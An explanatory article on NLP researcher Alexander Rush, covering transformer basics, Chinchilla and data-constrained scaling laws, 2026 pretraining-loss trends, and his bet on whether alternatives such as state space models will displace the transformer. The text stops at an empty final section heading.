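# Alexander Rush on scaling laws, data limits and the future of transformers

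## Rush's career and the basics of language-model scaling

Alexander Rush, who goes by Sasha, is a researcher in natural language processing, the part of computer science that builds systems for reading and writing human language. Much of his work since 2020 concerns what makes language models better. In those years, the industry has improved them mainly by training larger models on more text with more computation. Researchers describe the gains with scaling laws, formulas they fit to experiments and then use to predict how good a larger model will be.

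Rush co-wrote a 2023 paper on what happens to these formulas when training text runs short. He also holds the "No" side of a public bet with the researcher Jonathan Frankle on whether the transformer, the design behind most language models, will still dominate at the start of 2027. Until August 2026, he worked at Cursor, which sells AI tools to programmers, on the team behind the commercial coding model Composer.

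### Career

Rush earned his doctorate at MIT under Michael Collins. His thesis, *Lagrangian relaxation for natural language decoding* (2014), is about structured prediction, where the output has parts that must fit together, such as the grammatical tree of a sentence or a whole translation. There are too many possible outputs to check one by one. Researchers commonly used shortcuts that usually found a good output, and Rush worked on algorithms that could also guarantee they had found the best one.

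He then went to Facebook as a postdoctoral researcher in 2014, just as neural networks were taking over the field. In an interview with the Stanford linguist Chris Potts (2022), *Podcast episode*, Rush recalled feeling like an outsider that year and struggling to "rewire my brain" around the new tools. According to his homepage, he was a professor at Harvard and then Cornell from 2016 to 2026, and also a researcher at Hugging Face from 2019 to 2024. Hugging Face, which maintains widely used open-source software for machine learning, had ten or fifteen employees when he arrived.

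His start date at Cursor is less certain. A third-party profile, The Org's *Sasha Rush*, lists February 2025, but its dates for Harvard and Hugging Face differ from his own. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026, as Cursor (2026) announced that day, and on 24 August Rush announced his last day there. No news of a new post had surfaced by early December. Many web pages, including an old copy of Rush's homepage, still describe him as a Cornell professor with a part-time job at Hugging Face, but both details are out of date.

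Three of Rush's early projects matter for his later views. One was OpenNMT (2017), a free toolkit for machine translation with neural networks, which he and his collaborators supported for about four years. It was the main result of his group's aim, stated on his Harvard page, to make its research "replicable and hackable with open-source code".

The year before, he and his student Yoon Kim had published a method called sequence-level knowledge distillation. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one. The existing technique trained the small model to match the large one's probabilities one word at a time. Kim and Rush instead had the large model translate each training sentence in full, then trained the small one on those translations as if people had written them. Training language models on text that another model produced is now common.

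The best known of the three is *The Annotated Transformer* (2018), a long blog post. Google researchers had introduced the transformer a year earlier in "Attention Is All You Need". Rush thought the paper was clear, but it had a reputation for being hard to implement, and he told Potts that the code Google released with it was tied to the company's own infrastructure and very difficult to read. He was already writing a version for OpenNMT, so he took the core, about 400 lines, and set it between the paragraphs of the original paper, with comments. His model was *The Annotated Alice*, an edition of *Alice in Wonderland* that explains the jokes. A workshop version followed that summer. Rush explained its purpose in the abstract, writing that open-source research should reproduce new results quickly and accurately, in a form that other people can use and change. He told Potts that the transformer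 was obviously useful for translation, but that he could not have guessed it would matter so much everywhere else.

### How a language model reads and predicts

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, each a word or a piece of one. In an example from Rush's post, the German word *Protokolldatei* (log file) becomes two tokens, *Protokoll* and *datei*. The first transformer for English and German used a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens, which can be combined to form nearly any word.

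Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model goes through an enormous body of text and, at every position, assigns a probability to each token in the vocabulary as the possible next one. The training procedure then nudges the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. To measure progress, researchers run the model on text it has not seen and compute the loss:

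$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $T$ is the number of tokens. A token adds 0.69 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 2.30 if the model gave it a probability of one tenth. A lower loss means better prediction. An average loss of 2 corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 1 in 7.

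To predict well, a model has to use tokens from further back. After "The paintings in the old hall", the next word is more likely to be "were" than "was", and the evidence for that sits at "paintings", not at the nearer "hall". Attention is the operation that fetches it. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector, and from it computes three more: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, it multiplies that token's query with the key of every token it may look at, which gives a score for each. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The result is the average of the values under those weights, so a token with a high score contributes most. For all tokens at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, this is

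$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of components in a query or key vector, keeps the scores from getting too large. The first transformer used $d_k = 64$. If the components are independent with variance 1, the raw scores have a standard deviation of 8, which is large enough that softmax can put almost all the weight on one token, leaving very small gradients for training. Dividing by 8 reduces the standard deviation to 1.

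A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer applies attention several times in parallel (eight times in the original) and then passes every token separately through a small conventional neural network. In a model that writes text, a mask hides all later tokens during training, since otherwise the model could copy the next token instead of predicting it.

A transformer connects any two tokens in one step, whereas in the convolutional networks used as alternatives in 2017, the number of steps grew with the distance between the tokens. The drawback is that a transformer has to compare every token with every earlier one. A text of 1,000 tokens has about half a million such pairs, and a text ten times as long has about a hundred times as many.

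Graphics processors can handle that load because nearly all the work is matrix multiplication, which they do extremely fast. Rush considers this very important. He told Potts that people at talks credit attention with human-like cleverness, and that it would be quite a coincidence if the design that runs fastest on today's hardware were also the smartest. He argued that the fit with the hardware is enough to explain the transformer's success, though he did not claim to know which way the causation runs.

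### The scaling law

In 2020 a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish trained transformers of many sizes on varying amounts of text and found that the loss fell with scale along a power law. Phillip Isola, who went through their paper in a 2024 lecture at MIT, gives the exponent for data as roughly 0.1. Doubling the text therefore multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.1}$, or 0.93, which is a fall of 7 percent. Reducing the loss by another 7 percent requires doubling the text again.

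Such returns are predictable, so a company can plan on them even though they sound poor. Isola says OpenAI's researchers chose the design of GPT-4 by comparing variants at perhaps a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of the final scale and extending the curve for each, then ran the full-sized training once.

Planning also means choosing between a bigger model and more text, because both draw on the same budget. Training takes about

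$$C \approx 6ND$$

arithmetic operations, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. (The 6 is two operations per parameter and token to make the prediction and about four to work out the correction.) A large model on little text can cost exactly as much as a small model on a lot. To find the better buy, one needs a formula with both quantities in it, and the standard one is

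$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

$E$ is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited text. It is above zero because language is not fully predictable. For example, many words can follow "She was born in". The term $A/N^a$ is the penalty for limited model size, and $B/D^b$ is the penalty for limited text. Researchers estimate all five constants from experiments. If $a$ is 0.3, for example, a model ten times as large has about half the size penalty.

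Text can become a bottleneck because the terms add. Enlarging the model shrinks only the middle term, so the loss cannot fall below $E + B/D^b$ without more text. The formula also assumes that each token is seen only once.

For a fixed budget $C$, the lowest loss comes where one percent more parameters would help exactly as much as one percent more tokens, that is, where $aA/N^a = bB/D^b$. Combined with $C \approx 6ND$, this gives

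$$N \propto C^{\,b/(a+b)}, \qquad D \propto C^{\,a/(a+b)}$$

If $a$ and $b$ are about equal, both exponents are one half, and model and text should grow in step.

### Twenty tokens per parameter

For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split of compute between model size and training text in three ways: by training models of fixed size for different lengths of time, by training models of different sizes with the same amount of compute, and by fitting the formula above. They concluded that the amount of text should double whenever the size of the model doubles, with a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter.

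They tested it with a model called Chinchilla. It had 70 billion parameters, so the rule asks for

$$20 \times 70 \text{ billion} = 1.4 \text{ trillion tokens,}$$

and training took about $6 \times (7\times10^{10}) \times (1.4\times10^{12}) \approx 5.9\times10^{23}$ operations. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had cost nearly the same but had split the budget very differently, with 280 billion parameters and, according to *EfficientLLM* (2025), some 300 billion tokens, or about one token per parameter. Chinchilla beat it across a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, it averaged 67.5 percent, over 7 points more than Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters.

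Like Gopher, GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces these low ratios to the 2020 OpenAI study, which based its advice on models that had not finished training. As a result, the study favoured large models and short training runs.

The finding that model size and the amount of training text should grow together has held up well. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the DeepMind analysis, lists other groups that reached the same conclusion. The specific ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is less certain. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) found it nearly optimal on the Pile, a different collection of text, and estimated that the penalty for departing from it hardly changes with the scale of training. But *Chinchilla Scaling* cites some work that found the best ratio is lower when the text is better.

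A more practical limit is that the rule is optimal only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses. It leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards, which is lower for a smaller model. A company that expects millions of users therefore has good reason to train a smaller model on well over 20 tokens per parameter, so in practice it may need more text than the rule implies.

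Even taken at face value, the rule is demanding. Putting $D = 20N$ into the cost formula gives $C \approx 120N^2$, and the budgets look like this:

| Parameters | Tokens at 20 per parameter | Training operations |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 5.9 × 10²¹ |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁷ |

Each step down the table takes a hundred times the computation and ten times the text. At three-quarters of an English word per token, Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens already equal about ten million books of 100,000 words each. Developers with enough money can buy chips for the extra computation, but they also have to find the extra text. Before 2022, they could put off that problem by making the model larger instead.

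Rush saw this difficulty as early as October 2022, when Potts remarked that models like GPT-3 were undertrained for their size. Rush agreed and added that this made them harder to replicate, because anyone who tried would now have to produce very large datasets of very high quality as well as find the computing power. Both, he said, take a great deal of time and labour.

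## How limited training text changes the scaling law

Developers who run short of new text can repeat the text they have. Until 2023, most developers of large language models avoided this. One experiment had found that repeating 0.1 percent of the training data a hundred times significantly harmed the model. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) studied the effect of repeating the whole dataset instead. An expected shortage of text motivated the study. MT-NLG, a model with 530 billion parameters, had trained on 270 billion tokens, but the Chinchilla rule calls for about 11 trillion at that size. Other researchers had estimated in 2022 that high-quality English text would run out by 2024.

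Rush is the second of the paper's nine authors. It appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2023, and a journal version followed in 2025.

### Four hundred training runs

The team trained more than 400 transformers with 10 million to 9 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens. All used the GPT-2 architecture, and nearly all were trained on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. Each smaller dataset was a subset of the larger ones, so that differences in loss would come from repetition rather than the choice of text.

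In one set of experiments, the model and the computation stayed fixed while the pool of unique text shrank. A model with 8.7 billion parameters, for example, always processed 178 billion tokens. When it trained on 44 billion tokens four times, its final loss was only 0.5 percent higher than when all 178 billion were new. But with 44 passes through the data, or epochs, the loss of some models began to rise partway through training. Scores on 19 language tasks followed the same pattern. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect, a model with 2.8 billion parameters averaged 20.9 after one epoch, 20.6 after four, 19.2 after 14 and 14.1 after 44.

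In another set, they held the text fixed and varied model size and the number of epochs. For 100 million tokens, the compute-optimal choice is a model of about 7 million parameters trained for a single epoch. The lowest loss came at roughly 20 to 60 times as many parameters and epochs, and it was less than half the loss of the single-epoch model. Training this way takes much more compute, but a single epoch leaves much of the text's value unused.

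### Effective data

To turn these results into a scaling law, Muennighoff and colleagues assumed that each repeat of a text is worth a fixed fraction of the previous one. If a repeat loses a share $\delta$ of its value each time, $U$ unique tokens repeated $R$ times after the first epoch are worth

$$U\left[1 + (1-\delta) + (1-\delta)^2 + \dots + (1-\delta)^R\right]$$

fresh tokens. For small $\delta$, this sum is close to a smoother expression, which the paper calls effective data:

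$$D' = U + U R_D^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R_D^{*}}\right), \qquad R_D^{*} = \frac{1-\delta}{\delta}$$

The new law replaces $D$ with $D'$. With no repeats, $D' = U$, and the law reduces to the Chinchilla formula. Fitting it to 182 of the runs gave $R_D^{*} = 15.39$, which means each epoch is worth about 94 percent of the one before.

Suppose a developer has 100 billion unique tokens. The last column below is the penalty for limited text, $B/D'^{\,b}$, calculated with the team's constants for C4 ($B \approx 1{,}488$ and $b \approx 0.353$).

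| Epochs | Tokens processed | Worth in fresh tokens | Penalty in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 billion | 100 billion | 0.196 |
| 4 | 400 billion | 373 billion | 0.124 |
| 16 | 1.6 trillion | 1.06 trillion | 0.085 |
| 40 | 4 trillion | 1.52 trillion | 0.075 |
| No limit | No limit | 1.64 trillion | 0.073 |

Training for four epochs is nearly as good as having four times the text. It reduces the penalty to 0.124, and 400 billion fresh tokens would have reduced it to about 0.120. Going from 16 epochs to 40 takes 2.5 times as much compute and lowers the penalty by only another 0.010. By the 40th epoch, a repeated token is worth about 8 percent of a fresh one, and repetition can never make the collection worth more than 16.4 times its size in fresh text.

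Parameters get a matching term. Let $U_N$ be the model size that the Chinchilla rule gives for the unique text, and let $R_N$ be the excess over that size, so that a model three times as large has $R_N = 2$. The effective number of parameters is

$$N' = U_N + U_N R_N^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R_N/R_N^{*}}\right)$$

with a fitted $R_N^{*}$ of 5.31. For 100 billion tokens, $U_N$ is about 5 billion parameters, and even an enormous model would count for no more than about 32 billion.

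Both corrections are necessary. The corrected formula explained 78 percent of the variation in loss across the 182 runs, compared with 14 percent for a formula that treats repeated text as new.

### Smaller models, more epochs

Muennighoff and colleagues used the two constants to reach the paper's best-known advice, which is to increase both the model size and the number of epochs, with epochs growing somewhat faster. Suppose both have grown to six times their starting values. An additional parameter then counts for 39 percent of an original one, while an additional repeated token counts for 72 percent of a fresh one. Processing either takes the same amount of computation, so the next unit of computation should go to more epochs.

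They tested this with 25 billion unique tokens and $9.3 \times 10^{21}$ operations. A model with 27 percent fewer parameters than the Chinchilla formula called for, trained for nearly ten epochs, reached a lower loss than the Chinchilla-sized model, which was trained for about seven.

They also applied the law to Galactica, a science model with 120 billion parameters trained for 4.25 epochs on 106 billion tokens. They calculated that 40 billion parameters and 12.75 epochs would have been better. Nobody trained that model, and they warned that the exact numbers depend on the text, since they had fitted the law to web pages, not scientific papers.

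### Code and filters

A developer who runs short of text can also add code instead of repeating prose. The team trained models of 4.2 billion parameters on 84 billion tokens and replaced part of the English text with Python code. Replacing up to half of it did not lower the average score on the 19 language tasks. Scores on two tasks rose as soon as any code was included. One task involves generating text from structured data, and the other, bAbI, tests simple reasoning. The team suggested that code may teach a model to keep track of changing facts over a long text.

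Developers discard a great deal of text before training, so another way to get more is to filter less. One filter the team tested kept only the quarter of the documents that a model trained on Wikipedia predicted best. This left 44 billion tokens, and training on them for nearly two epochs improved the scores. Another filter removed every document that shared a 100-character passage with another. This left 21 billion tokens, and training on them for four epochs brought no gain, though removing duplicates may have other benefits, such as less memorization. Filtering helped more on OSCAR, a noisier web collection. The team recommended filtering noisy text, adding code until the dataset has doubled, and then training for four epochs, which should be about as good as having eight times the text.

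Under the Chinchilla rule, eight times as much text supports only a 64-fold (8 × 8) increase in training compute. Once a developer has used up that increase, they cannot get another the same way.

### When repetition does harm

The 2023 formula predicts that loss flattens out as epochs increase but never rises, a weakness that Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledged. In their experiments, loss did rise when a large model saw a small collection many times, because the model started to memorize the collection and got worse at predicting anything else. This is known as overfitting. They left most such runs out of the fit, arguing that a developer can stop training or use a smaller model, and that better regularization (techniques that limit memorization) would probably prevent the damage. But they did not tune the regularization for each run.

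Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, a paper from Cornell, put the harm into the formula. They counted repeated tokens as fully useful and added a separate penalty for overfitting. In its simplest version, the law is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{\left(U(1+R)\right)^{b}} + P \cdot R \cdot \frac{N}{U}$$

with a single new constant, $P$. Doubling the model or halving the unique text doubles the penalty. A fuller version has four constants, and in it each additional epoch does more damage than the last.

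Under the 2023 law, more epochs always help at least a little, but under the new one, beyond a certain compute budget it is better to train a larger model for fewer epochs. Lovelace and colleagues tested this by training the model each law predicted would be best with 500 million unique tokens. They reported perplexity, the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

| Law | Choice for 10¹⁹ operations | Perplexity | Choice for 2 × 10¹⁹ operations | Perplexity |
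|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 390 million parameters, 8 epochs | 18.95 | 700 million parameters, 10 epochs | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 550 million parameters, 6 epochs | 18.65 | 950 million parameters, 7 epochs | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 700 million parameters, 5 epochs | 18.48 | 2.2 billion parameters, 3 epochs | 17.73 |

At the smaller budget, the three models perform similarly. Doubling the computation made the models chosen using the two older laws worse, while the model chosen using the new law improved. This supports the new law more strongly than a good fit to past runs would, because each model was chosen before anyone knew the result.

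In the table, the effective-data formula gives a larger model than Chinchilla's, but in 2023 it gave a smaller one. Lovelace and colleagues trace the conflict with the earlier advice to a methodological choice in the 2023 analysis. They also found that their law fits the published 2023 runs better than the original formula does. However, they included many runs that the original fit had left out as outliers, and a penalty for overfitting helps most on those runs.

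*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) provides independent support for an additive penalty. It studied training on natural text together with machine-written rewrites of it. Its formula explained 96 to 98 percent of the variation in loss with the penalty, but only 62 to 87 percent without it. Replacing the penalty with the 2023 effective-data term did no better than leaving it out. The penalty's advantage was greatest for the largest models reported, which had 3 billion parameters.

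So the advice to prefer small models and many epochs now looks doubtful. The more famous finding, that repeating data for about four epochs works nearly as well as using new data, holds up better, since the best settings under the new law used three to five epochs. The 2023 paper was also at least partly right about regularization. Lovelace and colleagues increased weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training, to ten times its usual strength and cut the overfitting penalty by about 70 percent. It is uncertain how far these results apply to commercial models, because the largest budget in the table is some 30,000 times smaller than Chinchilla's.

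### Pretraining loss in 2026

People who say that scaling laws are over may mean that the formulas no longer predict the loss, that developers cannot get the text the formulas call for, or that a lower loss no longer makes a model much more useful. There is no detailed record of Rush's own view. Rush gave an invited talk at a 2024 workshop on understanding foundation models, but the programme lists no title or abstract for it.

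Until recently, outsiders also had little data, because the leading companies kept the loss of their models secret. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed that developers use loss as a shared measure of progress. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on OpenAI's own code. In remarks quoted in the notes *GPT 4.5*, members of the GPT-4.5 team had earlier called that codebase their best test because they know it is not available online and so cannot be in the training data.

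According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a more recent model. This means the probability given to the right token rose from 37 to 40 and then 47 percent. Most of the improvement is very recent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend put the speedup at four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news article.

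The size of the jump is uncertain. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that OpenAI changed the way it splits text into tokens with GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the loss per token can change even when the model is no better or worse. The same post reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. The author doubts this but grants that the test set is small. Ord has also pointed out that newer models train on more code, which could make them look better on a test made of code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that this mattered little in open-weight models, because losses on code, web pages and other text were strongly correlated.

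The figures show loss by date, which limits what they can show about the formulas. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same models plotted against training computation, which is the plot needed to test a scaling law. Because a power law has diminishing returns, a sudden acceleration means that OpenAI was scaling up much faster, had found better methods, or both. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. That would fit the flat stretch in the data, where GPT-5.2 is barely ahead of GPT-4, a model almost three years older. None of this contradicts the idea of a scaling law. The experiments on repeated text are a better test of the formulas. The original formula failed in those experiments, but researchers found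 a replacement that predicts well.

A shortage of text has not stopped pretraining from improving. Some people feared that text would run out by 2024 and halt progress, but two years after that date, the loss at OpenAI was falling faster than ever. It is unclear whether the company found more text, made better use of what it had or generated new material, so the improvement does not prove that fresh text is plentiful.

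The most interesting of the three questions is whether a lower loss still makes models more capable. Pachocki thinks it does. According to overfeed.news' account of the post, OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and the company expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. But capability can also rise a lot without a lower loss. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining and so isn't captured by pretraining loss. Kaplan (2026) notes the same limitation in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 scaling study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, still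 calls loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own curve, which is also falling.

Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same pretraining loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of ability, rose by an estimated 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of that improvement, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent, did not depend on better prediction of text. Lower loss still went with higher ability in this sample. The closed models of the leading companies may differ.

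## The bet on transformers and the search for alternatives

The Chinchilla and repeated-data formulas come from experiments that trained only transformers, so they cannot show whether another design would do better. Rush has a bet with Jonathan Frankle on that question. Frankle was chief scientist of MosaicML, a startup that trained language models for other companies, and became chief AI scientist at Databricks when it bought MosaicML in 2023.

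Frankle bet Rush that on 1 January 2027 a "Transformer-like model" would still hold "the state-of-the-art position" in most benchmarked language tasks. This wording comes from a copy of the proposition in *Is attention all you need?*, a page on the forecasting site Manifold. They had made the bet by October 2022, when Rush told Potts that its website showed 1,500 days to go. Rush called it an "off-hand wager" in the abstract of *Do we need Attention?*, a 2023 talk at the MLSys conference. The proposition is loosely worded and does not define "Transformer-like" or list the benchmarks. Neither man named the stakes when he discussed the bet in interviews.

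### Why Rush bet against the transformer

Rush told Potts that he had become interested in S4, a model that performed well on various tasks with a design very different from the transformer's. He had also been writing a student conference talk about what had changed in transformers over five years. When he went back to *The Annotated Transformer*, he concluded, rather gloomily, that nothing important had changed. The innovations had come in datasets, pretraining and various extensions, and code from 2017 still looked much like current code. He wondered whether that could stay true for another five years.

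He also wanted to side with small-lab science. Albert Gu had led the work on S4 in a lab with a relatively small budget, and Rush wanted to believe that someone in that position could still come up with something radically new.

Even so, he expected to lose the bet. Developers of very large models have to collect the computing power and build the systems years ahead, and Rush guessed that they would not risk a major change of design, so even a better architecture might not displace the transformer. When Potts pointed out that cheaper training would leave more room to explore, Rush agreed and said the bet was as much about "the progress of science and the sociology of science" as about language processing.

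Hardware adds to this caution. Rush had already argued that the transformer's fit with graphics processors could explain its success, even if attention is not especially clever. He now described a loop in which transformers work, so manufacturers build chips around them, which makes transformers more dominant and alternatives harder to try. He thought this was bad in the long term, though perhaps the fastest route to larger models in the short term. If he is right, the transformer's lead is weak evidence that it is the best design, because the alternatives have never had the same investment.

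### Frankle's case

Frankle argues mostly from history. On the Latent Space podcast in May 2023, he said that fundamental improvements in architecture are "really hard to come by". Convolutional networks, the older standard for images, were still in use, and recurrent networks, the older standard for text, had lasted for decades. People were still building transformers much as they were first designed six years earlier, so he saw no reason to expect a change in the next four, and he said he looked forward to collecting on his bet with Rush.

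Frankle made a similar case in November 2024, in Redpoint's *Chief AI Scientist of Databricks Jonathan Frankle on Why New Model Architectures are Unlikely*. According to a machine-written summary by TubeGraph, he called the idea that something would suddenly overtake the transformer "ahistorical", because science moves in big leaps followed by long periods of consolidation. He also granted, according to the same summary, that nobody knows what would have happened if researchers had put the same effort into scaling up recurrent networks, which is close to Rush's point about hardware. The two men disagree more about how soon anyone will replace the transformer than about whether it is special.

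Frankle also addressed the question of causation, which Rush had left open. He said Google's researchers designed the transformer for the company's own TPU chips, which were poorly suited to recurrent networks. If so, the hardware helped shape the architecture from the start.

### How a state space model works

S4 is a state space model. It reads text one token at a time and keeps a memory of fixed size, a list of numbers $h$. At each token it updates the memory and then reads from it:

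$$h_t = A\,h_{t-1} + B\,x_t, \qquad y_t = C\,h_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the incoming token as a vector. The matrix $A$ determines how much of the old memory survives, $B$ determines what the new token adds, and $C$ determines what the model reads from memory and passes on as $y_t$. The model learns all three matrices during training.

If the memory is a single number, with $A = 0.9$ and $B = 1$, a token's contribution fades to $0.9^{10}$, or 0.35, of its original strength after ten more tokens, and to 0.005 after fifty. A real model has many of these numbers, which fade at different rates. Gu and his colleagues chose the starting values of $A$ so that the numbers together form a compressed summary of all the tokens so far.

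Recurrent networks also carry a memory forward, but they are slow to train because each step has to wait for the one before. S4 avoids the wait. Its update involves only multiplication and addition, so the steps can be written out as one sum:

$$y_t = CB\,x_t + CAB\,x_{t-1} + CA^2B\,x_{t-2} + \dots$$

The coefficients $CB$, $CAB$, $CA^2B$ and so on are the same at every position, so a computer can calculate them once and apply them to the whole text in parallel. To generate text, the model returns to the step-by-step form, and each new token takes the same amount of computation however long the text has become.

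A state space model run step by step therefore does about 100 times as much work on 100,000 tokens as on 1,000. Attention has to compare about five billion pairs of tokens instead of half a million, 10,000 times as many. Attention also needs more memory as the text grows, because the model keeps the keys and values of every earlier token. In Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, these take up about 131 kilobytes per token, or 13 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens.

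A model with a fixed-size memory cannot exactly recall arbitrarily long texts. A memory of $b$ bits has at most $2^b$ states, while the number of possible texts grows with length. Past some length, two different texts must leave the model in the same state, making them indistinguishable to it. A transformer can look back at the original tokens. In *Repeat After Me* (2024), Samy Jelassi and colleagues found that pretrained transformers were far better than pretrained state space models at copying text and at finding a number in a phone book included in the prompt.

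Another weakness of S4 for language is that $A$, $B$ and $C$ do not depend on the token, so the model cannot selectively remember a name and forget a filler word. Mamba, which Gu and Tri Dao introduced in December 2023, lets the current token affect how fast the memory fades, what goes into it and what comes out. The coefficients then differ between positions, which rules out S4's shortcut, so Gu and Dao replaced it with a fast parallel method for graphics processors. Their model with about 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice its size. Mamba narrows the gap in quality, but its memory is still finite.

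### Rush's papers on models with less attention

Rush worked on the alternatives himself. *Pretraining Without Attention*, which he wrote with Junxiong Wang, Jing Nathan Yan and Gu in December 2022, tested whether a model without any attention could match BERT, a Google transformer from 2018 that learns by filling in hidden words. Their model ran one state space layer forwards through the text and another backwards, then multiplied the result by a second signal computed from each token, a technique called gating. It matched BERT on GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tasks, and handled texts of 4,096 tokens without approximation, compared with BERT's usual 512.

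This was a striking result for a model that never compares one token with another. But it came at a small scale, on tasks that involve classifying short passages, where exact recall of distant text hardly matters. Writing long answers is a harder test. In a related project, *Efficient Diffusion Models without Attention*, Rush, Yan and Jiatao Gu (a different researcher from Albert Gu) made state space models the core of an image generator.

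By 2024, Rush's group had changed its approach. Companies were spending their money on transformers, so *The Mamba in the Llama*, by Wang, Daniele Paliotta, Avner May, Rush and Dao, started from a finished transformer and replaced much of its attention. This is possible because attention and state space models are closely related. Without the softmax function, which turns scores into weights, the output of attention at token $t$ is

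$$y_t = \sum_{s \le t} (q_t k_s^{T})\,v_s = q_t S_t, \qquad S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t^{T} v_t$$

where $q$, $k$ and $v$ are the queries, keys and values, written as rows. The sum over all earlier tokens collapses into a table $S_t$ that never grows, and the model updates it once per token. This is known as linear attention. It has the same form as a state space model, with the key controlling what goes into the memory and the query controlling what comes out. Wang and colleagues could therefore copy the transformer's trained query, key and value matrices into the new Mamba layers as a starting point, then train the result to imitate the original model.

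They did this for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters in under five days on eight graphics processors, using about 20 billion tokens. Meta had used some 15 trillion to train the original. The best version kept half of the attention layers and scored 7.35 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. It also won 29.6 percent of comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, after a correction for answer length. Versions with fewer attention layers scored lower. Another language model judges the answers in both tests, so they measure the quality of chat more than knowledge or reasoning. On a test that hides one fact in a long text, the converted model was almost perfect at 20 times the length it had trained on.

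*M1*, from April 2025, applied the same method to mathematical reasoning, where models write very long answers and a growing memory is the biggest problem. Wang, Rush, Dao and colleagues built a 3-billion-parameter hybrid that generated text more than three times as fast as a transformer of the same size. On competition problems, it only matched the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek R1, so its advantage was speed rather than accuracy for its size.

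### Diffusion language models

Rush also worked on changing how a model generates text. Standard language models write from left to right, one token at a time. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills in some of them at each step until none are left, so it can write several tokens at once and use context from both sides of each blank.

In *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2024), Subham Sahoo, Rush, Volodymyr Kuleshov and colleagues showed that such a model needs only a simple training objective. In one version, the procedure picks a random share $t$ between 0 and 1, hides each token with probability $t$, and scores the model on the hidden ones:

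$$L = \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\ \text{hidden}} -\log p(x_i \mid \text{visible tokens})\right]$$

The factor $1/t$ compensates for there being few tokens to score when $t$ is small. On One Billion Words, a collection of news text, the model reached a perplexity of at most 23.0, which came close to the 20.9 of a left-to-right transformer trained on the same amount of text but did not beat it. With a tenth of that training, the model reached 27.0, while the best earlier diffusion model had reached 32.8.

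The paper gives little support to Rush's side of the bet, because its main model is a transformer. Diffusion changes the training objective and the order in which text is generated, but the network that makes the predictions can stay the same. When Potts asked in 2022 whether diffusion would count, Rush said he was not sure about a model made mostly of transformer blocks and would have to talk to Frankle.

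### The rise of hybrids

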